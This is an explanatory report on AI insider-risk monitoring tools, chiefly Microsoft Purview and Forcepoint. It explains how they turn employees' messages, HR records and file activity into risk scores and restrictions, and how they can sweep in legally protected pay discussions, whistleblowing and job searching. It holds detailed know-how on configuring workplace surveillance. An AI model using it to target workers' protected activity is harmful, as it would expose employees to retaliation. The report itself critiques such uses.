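# AI Insider-Risk Monitoring and Legally Protected Employee Activity

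## What insider-risk monitoring is and which employee activity is protected

Insider-risk monitoring is the use of software to find employees who may leak data, commit fraud or otherwise harm the organization they work for. The software collects records of what people do at work, such as the files they open, the messages they send and the doors they badge through. It compares those records with fixed rules or past behavior and passes suspicious cases to an investigator. Employees can pose a risk through carelessness as well as malice, for example by falling for a phishing email or forwarding a work file to a private address to finish it at home.

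The systems that employers monitor also carry conversations that the law protects. In the United States, most private-sector employees may compare their pay and organize for better conditions, and an employee who reports fraud to a regulator is often protected by statute. Employers therefore search for insider threats among messages that also include protected activity, and the two can look much alike.

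### The tools and how vendors joined them

Data loss prevention (DLP) software monitors sensitive data leaving an organization. An administrator defines what counts as sensitive, such as card numbers, source code or any file labeled confidential. The software then checks outgoing material, including emails to outside addresses, uploads to personal cloud accounts and copies to USB sticks. When it finds sensitive data, it logs the transfer, blocks it or warns the sender, depending on its settings.

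Behavior analytics software models how each user normally works and scores departures from that pattern. Vendors call it user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA), where "entities" are machines and accounts. If an accountant who usually opens forty files a day opens four thousand one night, the software gives the accountant a high score, even if no rule marks any of those files as sensitive.

Communication monitoring scans what people write and say in email, chat, calls and now prompts to AI systems. The simplest version searches for keywords from a list. More recent products use classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "unauthorized disclosure".

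Insider-risk management combines all of these signals with personnel information, such as a resignation date or a poor performance review. It then computes a risk score for each employee and opens a case file on those who score high.

Vendors now sell these functions together. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024), a study for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, describes how they connect in products from Microsoft and the US security vendor Forcepoint. Microsoft sells insider-risk management, communication monitoring and DLP under one name, Purview. Their alerts can flow into Sentinel, Microsoft's system for analyzing security logs, which can process millions of log records a second and cover seven years of data. The inputs can include badge readers, web filters, Zoom, Salesforce and HR software such as Workday. Microsoft and other vendors have since added triage agents, language-model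 systems that summarize and rank alerts before a human investigator sees them.

When the parts of a monitoring system share data, a company that bought a tool to stop leaks can also use it to police conduct. Christl writes that the boundaries between information security, fraud prevention and the enforcement of company policy are blurring. The study draws on software documentation, training videos and marketing material, and was supported by a fund of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. It is good evidence of which features employers can turn on, but weak evidence of how many employers use them. Employers can also limit monitoring to a few people with access to sensitive material, or replace names with codes that only authorized staff can reverse.

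### Why employers monitor

Data theft is the most obvious reason companies monitor for insider risk. The Justice Department announced in 2024 that a grand jury had indicted a Google engineer for allegedly moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. In another case, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced charges against three engineers over trade secrets from Google and other firms, some of which allegedly went to Iran (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). Data loss prevention (DLP) software is designed to detect employees copying company files to personal accounts.

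Fraud is a second reason to monitor employees. A clerk who approves invoices from a company they secretly own, for example, may leave traces in payment logs and email long before an auditor notices. For US securities brokers, monitoring is mandatory. Rule 3110 of FINRA, their self-regulatory body, requires member firms to supervise their staff and review business correspondence and internal communications. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep such messages for at least three years.

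Employers also give reasons for monitoring that have less to do with wrongdoing. *Who's Got the Power?* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a white paper for two US advocacy groups on privacy and workers' rights, lists customer satisfaction, measuring performance and preventing staff turnover alongside safety and theft. Preventing turnover differs from the other reasons because an employee who is thinking of leaving has broken no rule.

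A 2026 case shows what employers fear and how they sometimes detect it. On September 30, OpenAI discovered an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press wire story, gives the government's account. Security footage showed an engineer near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. He had also used a productivity tool to look up building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI used its own models to help trace the device, called in the FBI and fired him. It reported no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the files that make up a trained AI model), source code or customer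 data.

The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9. He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to begin in January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on CNBC. Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting oral communications. On November 24 a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

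In this account, a physical object, cameras and a search log led to the engineer, and nothing depended on OpenAI reading what colleagues wrote to one another. The log meant little by itself, since people look up meeting rooms all day. Prosecutors also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Monitoring of company accounts would not ordinarily detect that. The case is a fair argument for guarding rooms and logging access, but a much weaker one for scanning everyone's chat.

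### Three messages that can look like leaks

In the first of three invented messages, an engineer writes to a teammate on the company chat: "I'm on $94,000 and the new hire got $108,000. What are you on? We should take this to Dana together." In the second, an accountant emails the SEC: "The attached spreadsheets show that we booked the March sales before the customers had signed." In the third, an analyst writes to a recruiter from a work laptop: "Thanks for the call. My CV and a list of this year's projects are attached."

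The engineer's message contains pay figures, which many companies class as confidential because a leaked payroll file exposes everyone in it. A rule that looks for salaries in outgoing or internal messages will match the chat as well as the file. Some employers have reportedly considered targeting the conversation itself. Frerick and colleagues cite a 2022 report by The Intercept that Amazon was considering a chat app for workers that would automatically block messages containing words such as "union", "grievance", "pay raise" and "compensation".

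In the US, Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to form and join unions, to bargain collectively, and to engage in "other concerted activities" for "collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection" (*Right of employees as to organization, collective bargaining, etc*, 2023). They may also refrain from these activities. "Concerted" means, roughly, acting with other employees or on their behalf, and it includes one employee trying to get others to act. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, describes concerted activity as group action to improve wages, benefits, and working conditions. These protections apply even if no union exists or is planned. For example, the Act clearly protects two colleagues who compare salaries so that they can raise the matter together.

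Section 7 can also protect employees who discuss their grievances outside the company. One example case published by the NLRB involves employees who spoke to a newspaper reporter, and an email to a reporter can look very much like a leak. Section 7 does not protect a purely personal gripe, made with no thought of acting with or for anyone else. It also may not protect a clerk who takes pay data from closed personnel files without permission.

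Frerick and colleagues cite surveys of union organizers in which the share of union elections with electronic surveillance by employers rose from 14 percent in 1999 to 32 percent in 2021. The actual share is uncertain because organizers can report only the surveillance they notice, and in a hostile campaign they may suspect some that is not there, but the rise is harder to explain by these errors.

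The accountant's email is a harder case for the software because it is technically a leak. The accountant copied internal documents and sent them to an outsider, perhaps after searching folders that an accountant in that job rarely opens, just as a thief would. The accountant differs from a thief in who receives the documents and why, but a rule that matches file types and outside addresses can't be used to detect either difference unless someone has added the regulator's address to it.

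Private-sector whistleblowers in the US are protected by many specific statutes rather than a single general one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards and stronger remedies for people who report to the SEC. Other statutes cover reports about workplace safety or fraud against the government, and employees who try to enforce labor law are protected against retaliation, as the NLRB notes in *Your Rights*. Protection can be strong, but it depends on the subject of the report, the employer and the recipient. If the accountant had sent the same spreadsheets to a newspaper, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not have helped.

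The analyst's message to the recruiter has an outside address, an attachment and a list of projects that may name clients. It also suggests that the analyst may soon leave. Insider-risk products commonly start scoring employees when they resign, because some people take files with them when they go. Christl found that Forcepoint even offered to assess whether employees were planning to quit.

Employees have the least legal protection when they look for another job. Most US employees work "at will", so their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, and no general federal statute forbids dismissing someone for job hunting. Some states restrict punishment for lawful conduct outside working hours, and Section 7 may apply when colleagues discuss leaving together in protest at their working conditions. Neither protection usually covers an analyst who quietly sends out a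 CV on a work laptop.

### Who falls outside the Act

The NLRB's authority under the National Labor Relations Act covers the great majority of non-government employers with a US workplace, including non-profits and businesses without a union, according to its *Jurisdictional Standards*. Retailers are covered if they do at least $500,000 of business a year.

Exclusions from the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) depend more on the worker than on the firm. The NLRB's *Are You Covered?* lists public employees at every level of government, agricultural and domestic workers, independent contractors, supervisors, people who work for a parent or spouse, and employees of airlines and railways covered by the Railway Labor Act. A supervisor punished for refusing to violate the NLRA may still have a claim. *Building Worker Power in Cities & States* (2024), from Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just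 Economy, adds groups that the NLRA covers only partly or not at all, including incarcerated workers and certain student workers. The NLRA protects undocumented workers, but not all of its remedies are available to them.

The exclusion of supervisors matters most in offices where these tools are common. Whether someone is a supervisor depends on their actual authority, such as the power to hire or discipline using independent judgment, rather than their job title. If the engineer who wrote about the $94,000 salary is a "team lead", the text of the message is not enough to determine whether federal law protects it. Some state laws protect workers whom federal law excludes. California, for example, has a separate labor relations law for farm workers, and the state also forbids employers to punish employees, including supervisors, for disclosing their own wages.

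### Who enforces the rules

The NLRB's General Counsel, a presidential appointee, investigates charges and decides which to prosecute, and the members of the Board decide the cases. The General Counsel's refusal to prosecute normally ends the matter, so a new appointee can change employers' legal risk even if the statute stays the same. The agency can open a case only after someone files a charge, and an employee who never learns that software flagged a message about pay is unlikely to file one.

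The SEC enforces securities law. It pays awards to some people who report fraud to it, and its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede people from reporting to it. The SEC also requires brokers to keep their employees' messages, so the archive a brokerage must maintain may contain evidence of who wrote to the SEC.

Data-protection regulators can examine whether an employer had a lawful reason to scan employees' messages at all, even if no message contained protected activity, and they can fine the employer or order it to stop. Each EU member state has an independent authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation, and the United Kingdom has one for its own version. The United States has no federal counterpart, though California has a privacy agency that enforces a state law covering employees' data.

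## How a message becomes an alert and a risk score

Microsoft's published documentation for Purview is detailed enough for an outsider to trace how a chat message can end up in a case file. The two most relevant Purview products are Communication Compliance, which scans what employees write and flags messages that match a policy, and Insider Risk Management, which scores what employees do, mostly with files, and raises alerts about individuals. If an employer connects the two, a chat message can affect its sender's risk score.

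Like Christl's study, the documentation shows which features employers can turn on, but not how many have. Microsoft leaves all global insider-risk indicators off until an administrator selects them.

### Capturing the text

An administrator first chooses which channels and people to monitor. Microsoft lists channels including Outlook email, Teams chat, the staff social network Viva Engage, the AI assistant Copilot and outside apps such as WhatsApp. A policy can cover the whole company or a selected group. If it covers a group, Purview can also count matching messages from people outside the group and recommend adding them. The administrator sees only totals for these people until they are added to the policy, but the software must scan their messages to produce those totals.

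Communication Compliance scans new messages every hour. Microsoft says detection takes one hour for the text of emails, Teams chats, meeting transcripts and Copilot prompts, and up to 24 hours for attachments and words inside images.

When a message matches a policy, Microsoft's Communication Compliance software stores a separate copy. It keeps the copy for one year unless the employer chooses one month, six months or seven years, according to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*. The employer's ordinary retention rules determine how long the original is kept. Communication Compliance stores no copy of a message that doesn't match a policy.

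### Matching words and categories

Purview comes with patterns for card, bank account and passport numbers, and an employer can write its own or upload a dictionary of keywords in any language. The dictionary limit is 100 kilobytes after compression, enough for thousands of terms.

Microsoft also supplies trained classifiers. The listed categories include threats, discrimination, harassment, profanity, corporate sabotage, customer complaints and several kinds of financial misconduct. Another, "unauthorized disclosure", is meant to find people sharing content "explicitly designated as confidential or internal" with someone who should not have it. None of the listed categories covers pay, organizing or job searching. An employer that wanted Communication Compliance to find those conversations would have to write keywords or patterns, because the product does not accept customer-trained classifiers.

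Ready-made templates combine these tools. The template for inappropriate text applies the threat, discrimination and harassment classifiers to email, Teams and Viva Engage, and sets the share of matches for review at 100 percent. The financial-compliance template, which includes unauthorized disclosure, sets that share at 10 percent.

In a roadmap entry, *RM169212* (2023), Microsoft announced language-model classifiers that detect hate and violence and give each message a severity score. The current set also covers sexual content and self-harm, and a message that scores 4 or higher appears as an alert. Microsoft's older classifiers skip messages below a minimum length, while the newer ones need only a few words (Microsoft gives the minimum as three in one place and five in another). A curt chat reply can therefore be enough to raise an alert. Microsoft calls the newer classifiers highly accurate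 but gives no error rates alongside the description.

### The events that start scoring

Insider Risk Management does not normally score an employee until a triggering event occurs. The event depends on the template the administrator chose. Microsoft describes about a dozen templates, and the ones below show the main kinds of trigger.

| Template | What starts the scoring | What the software then scores |
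|---|---|---|
| Data theft by departing users | A resignation or termination date from the HR system, or deletion of the user's account | Downloads, printing and copying to personal cloud storage |
| Data leaks | A high-severity DLP alert, or a transfer of data that the administrator has selected as a trigger | Downloads, file sharing, printing and copying to personal cloud storage |
| Data leaks by risky users | An improvement plan, poor review or change of job level from the HR system, or messages with threatening, harassing or discriminatory language | Downloads and copying to personal cloud storage |
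| Security policy violations by risky users | The same HR events or messages | Installing malware or disabling security features |

The HR events arrive through a connector, a scheduled import from the employer's personnel records. HR sets off the departing-user template by recording a resignation date. An analyst's earlier email to a recruiter does not set it off, though the email's attachment could still set off a data-leak policy.

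Poor reviews count because Microsoft treats them as "employment stressors" that can make harmful behavior more likely, though it acknowledges that most users do not respond maliciously to such events. An employee who gets a bad review therefore comes under closer examination without having done anything to a file. Microsoft used to call these templates policies for "disgruntled users" (Redmond Channel Partner, 2020), and the setup table for the current templates still refers to "disgruntlement indicators".

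Messages can start the scoring too. If the administrator selects that option, Purview creates a dedicated communication policy that applies its threat, harassment and discrimination classifiers to messages from every user in the organization. Anyone who sends five or more flagged messages within 24 hours automatically comes into scope for the insider-risk policy. Microsoft says this can take up to 48 hours. All insider-risk investigators become reviewers of the communication policy, and an administrator can change its classifiers, conditions and the people it covers.

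Microsoft said in a 2024 version of its settings documentation that message indicators detect stressors such as "failure to take criticism" and an inability to work with a team. A classifier for threats or slurs does not measure either of those, and Microsoft's description could encourage an investigator to read a flagged message as evidence of a difficult employee.

The "risky AI usage" template extends scoring to what employees type into AI systems. It requires a browser extension on the employee's device. It focuses on detecting visits to generative AI websites, and prompts and answers that contain sensitive information in Microsoft's Copilot products and in AI agents. Microsoft recommends adding the HR connector, to identify departing users, and a communication policy, to find inappropriate messages. An administrator who follows that advice can combine an employee's prompts, chat and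 resignation date in one policy.

### From activity to a score

Once an employee is in scope, the software scores the activities that the administrator has selected. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* explains several things that raise the score:

- Activity that involves priority content, such as a confidential project site or files with a particular label, scores higher than the same activity elsewhere.
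- Sequences of events score as a unit. An employee who downloads files, renames them, emails them out and then deletes them has completed all four stages that the software looks for.
- Cumulative transfers count when someone sends out more than is normal for the organization over 30 days. The software can also compare the person with peers who have similar job titles or use the same SharePoint sites.

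The alert's overall score also reflects the type and frequency of the activity and the user's history. Microsoft lists these factors but not their weights. The software converts the score into a low, medium or high severity level, and Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities* states that customers cannot customize this conversion. The software adds new findings to a single alert for each employee. If nobody reviews the alert while activity accumulates, its severity can rise.

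A flagged message can now add to an employee's risk score as well as start the scoring. *MC788976* (2024), a Microsoft notice to administrators, announced indicators that bring Communication Compliance matches from channels including email, Teams and Copilot into Insider Risk Management. These indicators covered set categories, such as inappropriate content and possible breaches of financial rules. A later notice, *MC1074097* (2025), let administrators select any Communication Compliance policy as an indicator, with worldwide release planned for October 2025. The later change matters more for protected activity because employers can build policies from their own keyword lists, an option Microsoft documents. A policy built to find talk about pay could therefore raise an employee's risk score, although Microsoft does not give this example.

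After an administrator has selected the indicators, investigators can request a report covering up to 90 days of any user's activity, even if that person has never set off a trigger or had an alert. Microsoft suggests these reports for cases such as a tip about an employee.

### Ranking by the triage agent

Microsoft released its triage agent for Insider Risk Management between late November and mid-December 2025, according to the notice *MC1180884* (2025). The agent sorts alerts from active policies into "Needs attention", "Less urgent" and "Not categorized". It also writes a summary and an explanation of each ranking. Analysts can run it on a schedule or on one alert at a time.

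Microsoft states that the insider-risk agent ranks alerts by the activity involved and by attributes of the user, including membership in a priority group and the number of active cases. During its preview, the agent analyzed only the content of SharePoint files and skipped alerts that contained only email or device activity. It was therefore poorly equipped to interpret a chat message, regardless of how the classifiers had labeled it.

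In 2026, Microsoft extended the agent to summarize patterns of behavior and show analysts the employee's role, last working date and previous alerts (*MC1246005*, 2026). Administrators have to turn the extension on. *RM557683* (2026), a roadmap entry last updated in July, lists it as launched. MSlotwinski (2026), a Microsoft employee, adds in *Introducing a faster, more intelligent, end-to-end insider risk investigation experience* that a new "reasoning layer" analyzes the logs in several steps to find patterns. A mistaken alert may make the employee's next alert look more serious, although Microsoft does not explain how much weight past alerts carry.

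It is less clear to what extent the agent uses messages. Microsoft's training module *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* lists "communication patterns" among the signals the agent examines, along with employment status and role changes. The phrase could mean the wording of messages, or only their number and recipients.

Language models also let analysts describe what they want in ordinary sentences. In the DLP version of the agent, the software converts an administrator's typed instruction into a logical rule, applies it to the content of documents, and raises the alert's priority if there is a match. Microsoft gives the example of an administrator who wants alerts about tax or finance documents that contain more than five card or Social Security numbers. The published rule changes "more than five" to "at least five", and by the usual order of logical operations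 it would also match any tax document, even one with no such numbers. An administrator who reads only the plain-language version would miss these differences.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether plain-language instructions work for insider-risk alerts. The training module presents them as a feature of the insider-risk agent and suggests asking for cases in which someone shared design documents after resigning, but the agent overview limits them to DLP. The 2025 release notice may explain the conflict, because in it Microsoft said it was disabling the feature in the insider-risk agent and would restore it in 2026. Either way, the documented instructions apply to the contents of documents, so the feature is not an established way to rank employees by the opinions they express in chat.

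The agent's summaries are reaching more people. A 2026 update combined ordinary alerts and those handled by the agent in a single queue, according to Petri's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management Gets New Unified Alert Experience*. Microsoft then began adding the summaries to alerts in Defender, its security product, in a rollout scheduled for mid-August to December (*MC1438568* (2026)). Staff who work mainly on hacking and malware may now see an insider-risk summary about a colleague.

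### Human review and the case file

A reviewer who opens a flagged message in Communication Compliance sees its full text and the condition it matched. By default, Purview replaces the names of senders and recipients with codes. For Teams chats, the reviewer can read up to five messages on either side and then load up to 20. The software labels each message as positive, negative or neutral, and Microsoft advises reviewers to start with the negative ones. A complaint about working conditions is likely to be negative, so this label could move a protected grievance up the queue.

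The reviewer can dismiss the match, tag it, escalate it, notify the sender or remove the message from Teams. If the employer has allowed the two products to share data, the reviewer also sees the sender's insider-risk severity and recent activity alongside the message.

Insider Risk Management has its own review process, in which an analyst can dismiss an alert, add it to an existing case or open a new one. Analysts can dismiss up to 400 alerts at once, and Copilot can summarize an alert without anyone opening it. In a case, the Content explorer tool automatically collects the files and emails connected with the alert. Investigators can add notes, send the employee a reminder or transfer the case to Purview's legal-discovery product, where lawyers preserve and export evidence.

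Two changes from 2026 let investigators read an employee's text sooner and more quickly involve the people who can punish the employee. MSlotwinski describes a preview feature that lets investigators read supported files and messages before they open a case. Another lets them open a case immediately, start working with legal or HR staff, and collect evidence later. Reading the text early can clear an innocent employee sooner, but it also lets an investigator read a private exchange based only on an alert.

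### Whether a score can act before anyone reads the message

Microsoft says in its description of Communication Compliance that human reviewers must view a message before action is taken, and that an investigator's review precedes any automatic action. But in its guide to risky-user templates, Microsoft says that communication alerts "don't need to be triaged, remediated, or changed in status" to feed an insider-risk policy, wording that was still there in April 2026.

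Both statements can be true because they concern different steps. The promise covers actions taken in Communication Compliance, such as removing a message from Teams or warning its sender. It does not cover the signal that passes to Insider Risk Management. Five flagged messages can bring their sender into scope for scoring before anyone has checked whether the classifier was right. At that point the employee has not lost anything, but the software has begun to score their other activity.

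Adaptive Protection, an optional feature, makes this more serious. It assigns users a Minor, Moderate or Elevated risk level and adjusts their restrictions as the level changes. An Elevated user might lose the ability to share sensitive files or, under a Conditional Access policy, to open Office 365 apps. According to Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection*, a high-severity alert is one built-in criterion for the Elevated level, and the administrator can choose to count alerts the software has generated as well as those a person has confirmed. A score can therefore lead to restrictions on someone's access before an investigator has looked at the alert.

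The default setup limits this effect. Its DLP restrictions start in test mode and its access block starts in report-only mode, so they only record what they would have done until an administrator activates them. The default insider-risk policy starts scoring when someone transfers data, rather than when someone sends heated messages, though an administrator can choose a different template. Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies* says that policies on AI use only detect activity until the employer enables Adaptive Protection.

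Suppose an employer has connected the risky-user template to Adaptive Protection and activated the restrictions. Classifiers flag five of an employee's messages in one day, which brings the employee into the policy's scope. A few days later the employee downloads and emails a batch of files, which produces a high-severity alert, and Adaptive Protection blocks further sharing. This can happen without anyone reading the five messages. The messages alone would not ordinarily lead to the block, because they only start the scoring and the file activity must then look serious. Microsoft documents each step separately, so the full sequence is an inference from its documentation.

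A risk level lasts seven days by default and ends early if an investigator dismisses the alert. The employer can extend the period to 30 days or keep the level in place after a dismissal. For employers that turn on Adaptive Protection for the first time, Purview automatically preserves for 120 days anything an Elevated user deletes from email or company file storage. Insider Risk Management can show investigators codes instead of names, but names become visible at this stage because, as Microsoft notes, DLP and Conditional Access do not anonymize them.

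### What happens to the salary message

The engineer's message compared a $94,000 salary with a new hire's $108,000 and proposed taking the matter to Dana. If the engineer sends it in Teams at a company whose communication policies cover all staff, the software scans it within about an hour.

Microsoft's own classifiers would probably not flag the message, because it contains no threat, slur or harassment. Nobody has marked the figures as confidential, so the message also falls outside the published definition of unauthorized disclosure. A reply such as "keep this confidential" might bring the exchange closer to that category. These are inferences from Microsoft's definitions, and a classifier's behavior may not match its definition in practice.

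The employer's own rules are more likely to catch the message. A keyword list containing "salary" and "pay raise" would miss it, but a pattern for dollar amounts, perhaps written to stop leaks of payroll files, would match it. The message can also reach a reviewer without matching any rule. If the teammate answers "Is that base salary?", the keyword list flags the reply, and the reviewer can see the engineer's message just above it.

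If the engineer's message matched, Communication Compliance keeps a copy for a year by default. If only the reply matched, the software does not keep the surrounding conversation after the reviewer resolves the match. The reviewer can still download the conversation as an image, with a separate file of details about each message.

The engineer's name may be hidden at first, but the text includes an exact salary and refers to a recent hire and a manager called Dana. Those details would be enough for many people in HR to identify the writer. The downloaded file also has fields for user IDs and user names.

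A flagged message affects the engineer's risk score only if an administrator has selected that communication policy as an indicator and the engineer is in scope for an insider-risk policy. A poor review last month could have put the engineer in scope. If both conditions are met, the message counts alongside downloads and file transfers. An analyst who relies on a summary might learn that a communication policy had flagged the engineer but not that the message was about pay.

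The engineer's message could also turn up in a search. Microsoft offers a separate "posture agent", in preview, that takes plain-language requests, searches documents, emails, messages and Copilot interactions, and returns a summary with a risk analysis. Microsoft presents it as a way to find sensitive data and does not give searching for conversations about salaries as an example, but nothing in its description suggests that the agent would refuse such a request.

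The engineer might then paste the exchange into Copilot and ask for help writing to Dana. The software scans that prompt too, and if a policy flags it, Microsoft shows the reviewer everything the engineer typed.

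## What vendors and employers set the tools to find

Some vendors have offered ready-made searches that go well beyond Microsoft's. Christl gives the fullest public account, which covers Forcepoint in detail. Forcepoint's behavior analytics product came with models for detecting whistleblowing, money trouble and negative feelings, as well as data theft.

Christl did most of the Forcepoint research between 2021 and 2023. In late 2023 the private equity firm TPG bought Forcepoint's government business for $2.45 billion, and the business was then renamed Everfox. By August 2024 Everfox appeared to be the company selling the behavior analytics and insider-threat products, while Forcepoint kept its commercial security business. The findings therefore describe what Forcepoint offered up to the sale, and Everfox may have changed the products since.

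### Thirty models of a risky employee

Christl reproduces 30 of the product's pre-built models, most of them from a 2021 user manual. The software scored each employee on each model and combined the results into scores for broader scenarios, such as "data exfiltration". It then showed the employer a ranked list of the people it rated most suspicious over the last 24 hours. The models fall roughly into four kinds.

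| Kind | Forcepoint's model | What raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Data movement | External data movement | Unusual volumes of data leaving the network |
| Data movement | Data reconnaissance | Searching for data across the company |
| Misconduct | Sexual harassment | Messages that suggest an incident |
| Misconduct | Corporate espionage | Contact with competitors that mentions the company's intellectual property |
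| Mood | Negative sentiment | Negative wording and "improper discussions" |
| Mood | Financial distress | Messages that suggest money trouble |
| Mood | Recipient cardinality | Talking to fewer colleagues than before |
| Dissent | Whistleblowing | Contact with media sites and signs of willingness to leak |
| Dissent | Oversight evasion | Signs in messages of trying to avoid oversight |

Forcepoint's "negative workplace behavior" scenario grouped sexual harassment and workplace violence with negative sentiment, financial distress, low productivity and signs that someone planned to leave. An investigator could not tell from the scenario's score alone whether an employee was harassing someone or was unhappy and looking for another job.

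The data-movement models are closest to ordinary security work. Christl accepts that monitoring files may sometimes be justified to prevent industrial espionage, but objects to using the same monitoring to stop leaks to the press.

A Forcepoint promotional video shows how the models worked together. It follows an airport employee suspected of drug trafficking, who had searched for how to get drugs through airport security and whose badge had failed to open a door. The employee then sent an email containing the words "debt" and "package", which the software labeled "financial risk communication" and "trafficking logistics". The searches had already given good reason for suspicion, but an employee who had made no such searches could use the same two words to write about a credit card bill and a late delivery.

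Employers have reason to look for misconduct such as harassment, because they can be liable if they ignore it. But Christl doubts that scanning everyone's communication is an appropriate way to address it. Forcepoint's manual recommended monitoring all employees.

### How a search for bad moods finds complaints

Forcepoint detected negative sentiment with a keyword list that the employer could edit. The official list included "anger", "disappointed" and "mockery". Many people write "disappointed" after a pay review. If the engineer's teammate had answered the message about the $108,000 new hire with "I'm really disappointed", the reply would have contained a listed word.

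The vendor reasoned that unhappy people are more likely to do harm. A 2017 Forcepoint presentation gave "disgruntled employees" who had a "huge fight with the boss" as an example of an insider threat. Christl found that IBM promised to assess "emotions" in communications, and that Microsoft suggested Sentinel could help identify a "disgruntled employee who just got passed over for a promotion". Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, openly combined security, risk and productivity monitoring in one product.

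Software that searches for unhappiness may well help detect a few cases of theft or sabotage. It will also find people who are organizing, whether or not the employer intends it, because organizing usually starts with workers complaining to one another.

None of the 30 models targeted union activity by name, and the closest were those for dissent. Forcepoint placed whistleblowing under "illicit workplace behavior", next to corporate espionage, and its presentation listed "internal activists" who leak information to journalists as threats. In 2015 the chipmaker Intel also listed activists as insider threats and defined them as "highly motivated supporters of a cause".

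Forcepoint's separate web-filtering product came closer to covering union organizing. It sorted websites into risk classes, and the "productivity loss" class included games, shopping and online auctions, but also job searching, religion, health, abortion, political organizations and "worker organizations", which covered union websites. Employers could use these default classes to filter or report on web traffic, but the classification does not show that any of them blocked union sites.

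Insider-risk vendors are now extending their products to AI. For example, DTEX expanded its platform in June 2026 to cover companies' AI agents and their use of generative AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DTEX Expands AI Risk Management Platform to Secure Enterprise AI Agents* (2026).

### Products built to predict organizing

Software that openly tries to predict organizing has come mainly from a different industry, the consultants US employers hire to help them defeat union campaigns. Frerick and colleagues write that in 2021 IRI Consultants gathered details about hospital employees, including their personality, finances, health, family background and union activity, and scored each worker on how likely they were to organize or vote for a union.

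Perceptyx sells employee surveys. Frerick and colleagues say its tools combine survey answers with sales, productivity and ethnicity data to predict which locations, teams and individuals are more likely to organize. Their sources are a company post from 2019 and an article from 2020, so the product may have changed.

With these products, an employer can use surveys and personnel files to learn a lot about which employees are likely to support a union, without access to private chats. Limits on reading messages would not prevent this.

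### Reading staff messages for mood

Aware, a company in Columbus, Ohio, sells AI that analyzes messages in Slack, Teams, Zoom and similar apps. Field reported in *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* (CNBC, 2024) that Aware named Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks, Nestlé and AstraZeneca as clients. Aware's repository held about 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees, and the company confirmed that it trained its models on clients' data.

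Aware sells two main tools. The analytics tool tracks sentiment and "toxicity" across groups of employees, and Jeff Schumann, the chief executive, said it cannot flag individuals by name. With the eDiscovery tool, a client defines a policy, for example on violent threats, and chooses who may see the names of employees whose messages break it. About 80 percent of Aware's business was in governance, risk and compliance.

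AstraZeneca told CNBC that it used Aware's eDiscovery tool but did not use analytics to monitor sentiment or toxicity. Delta said it used both eDiscovery and analytics, to follow trends, gather feedback from employees and others, and keep legal records of its social media platform. Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks and Nestlé did not respond, so the evidence about them comes only from Aware.

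Grouping the results gives individuals limited protection, because clients can sort messages by age, location, division, tenure and job function. In a small office, a few of those details may point to one person. Grouped results can also be sensitive. Schumann gave the example of a client learning that employees over 40 in one part of the US disliked a policy change because of its cost. That is a shared complaint about working conditions, and the employer may learn of it before the employees have decided to do anything.

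Jutta Williams of Humane Intelligence, an AI accountability nonprofit, said that an employee disciplined over a flagged message may struggle to respond without seeing all the data. Schumann replied that Aware's models do not decide or recommend discipline and that each flag comes with its full context. But that context goes to the investigators, so it does not solve the employee's problem.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, described a simpler method on the *All-In* podcast. Salesforce owns Slack, and Benioff uses Slackbot, Slack's AI assistant, to ask questions about the company. One of his examples was "What are my employees upset about?", according to Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations*. That article left out the company's correction. According to Fast Company, a Salesforce representative told Business Insider that Benioff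 meant public, companywide channels, not private messages. Slack added that its AI features use only data that the person asking can already open.

If that is right, Slackbot showed Benioff only what any Salesforce employee could have read, but it spared him the work of reading it. An employee who complains in a channel with thousands of members may reasonably expect the chief executive never to see the post, and that expectation no longer holds. An executive can type a question into a chat assistant without an administrator writing a policy or selecting a classifier, and the documented safeguards of insider-risk products, such as replacing names with codes, do not obviously apply.

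### Amazon and Whole Foods

Amazon provides the most explicit examples of an employer treating organizing as a risk. In 2020 it advertised for an intelligence analyst in its security operations who would work on confidential topics "including labor organizing threats against the company". Christl quotes a passage from the advertisement that also mentions "organized labor, activist groups" and "hostile political leaders". Amazon wanted someone who had experience with large data analytics software and would learn to use a broad range of the company's own data.

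Hackett (2020) reported in *After public outcry, Amazon deletes listings for 2 intelligence jobs* that Amazon removed the advertisement and a second one for a senior analyst on September 1. A spokesperson told Vice that the post "was not an accurate description of the role" and that Amazon had published it in error, but did not answer follow-up questions about the mistake. Amazon then posted a version without the most contentious phrases. The advertisement shows what someone at Amazon thought the job involved, but not what any analyst later did.

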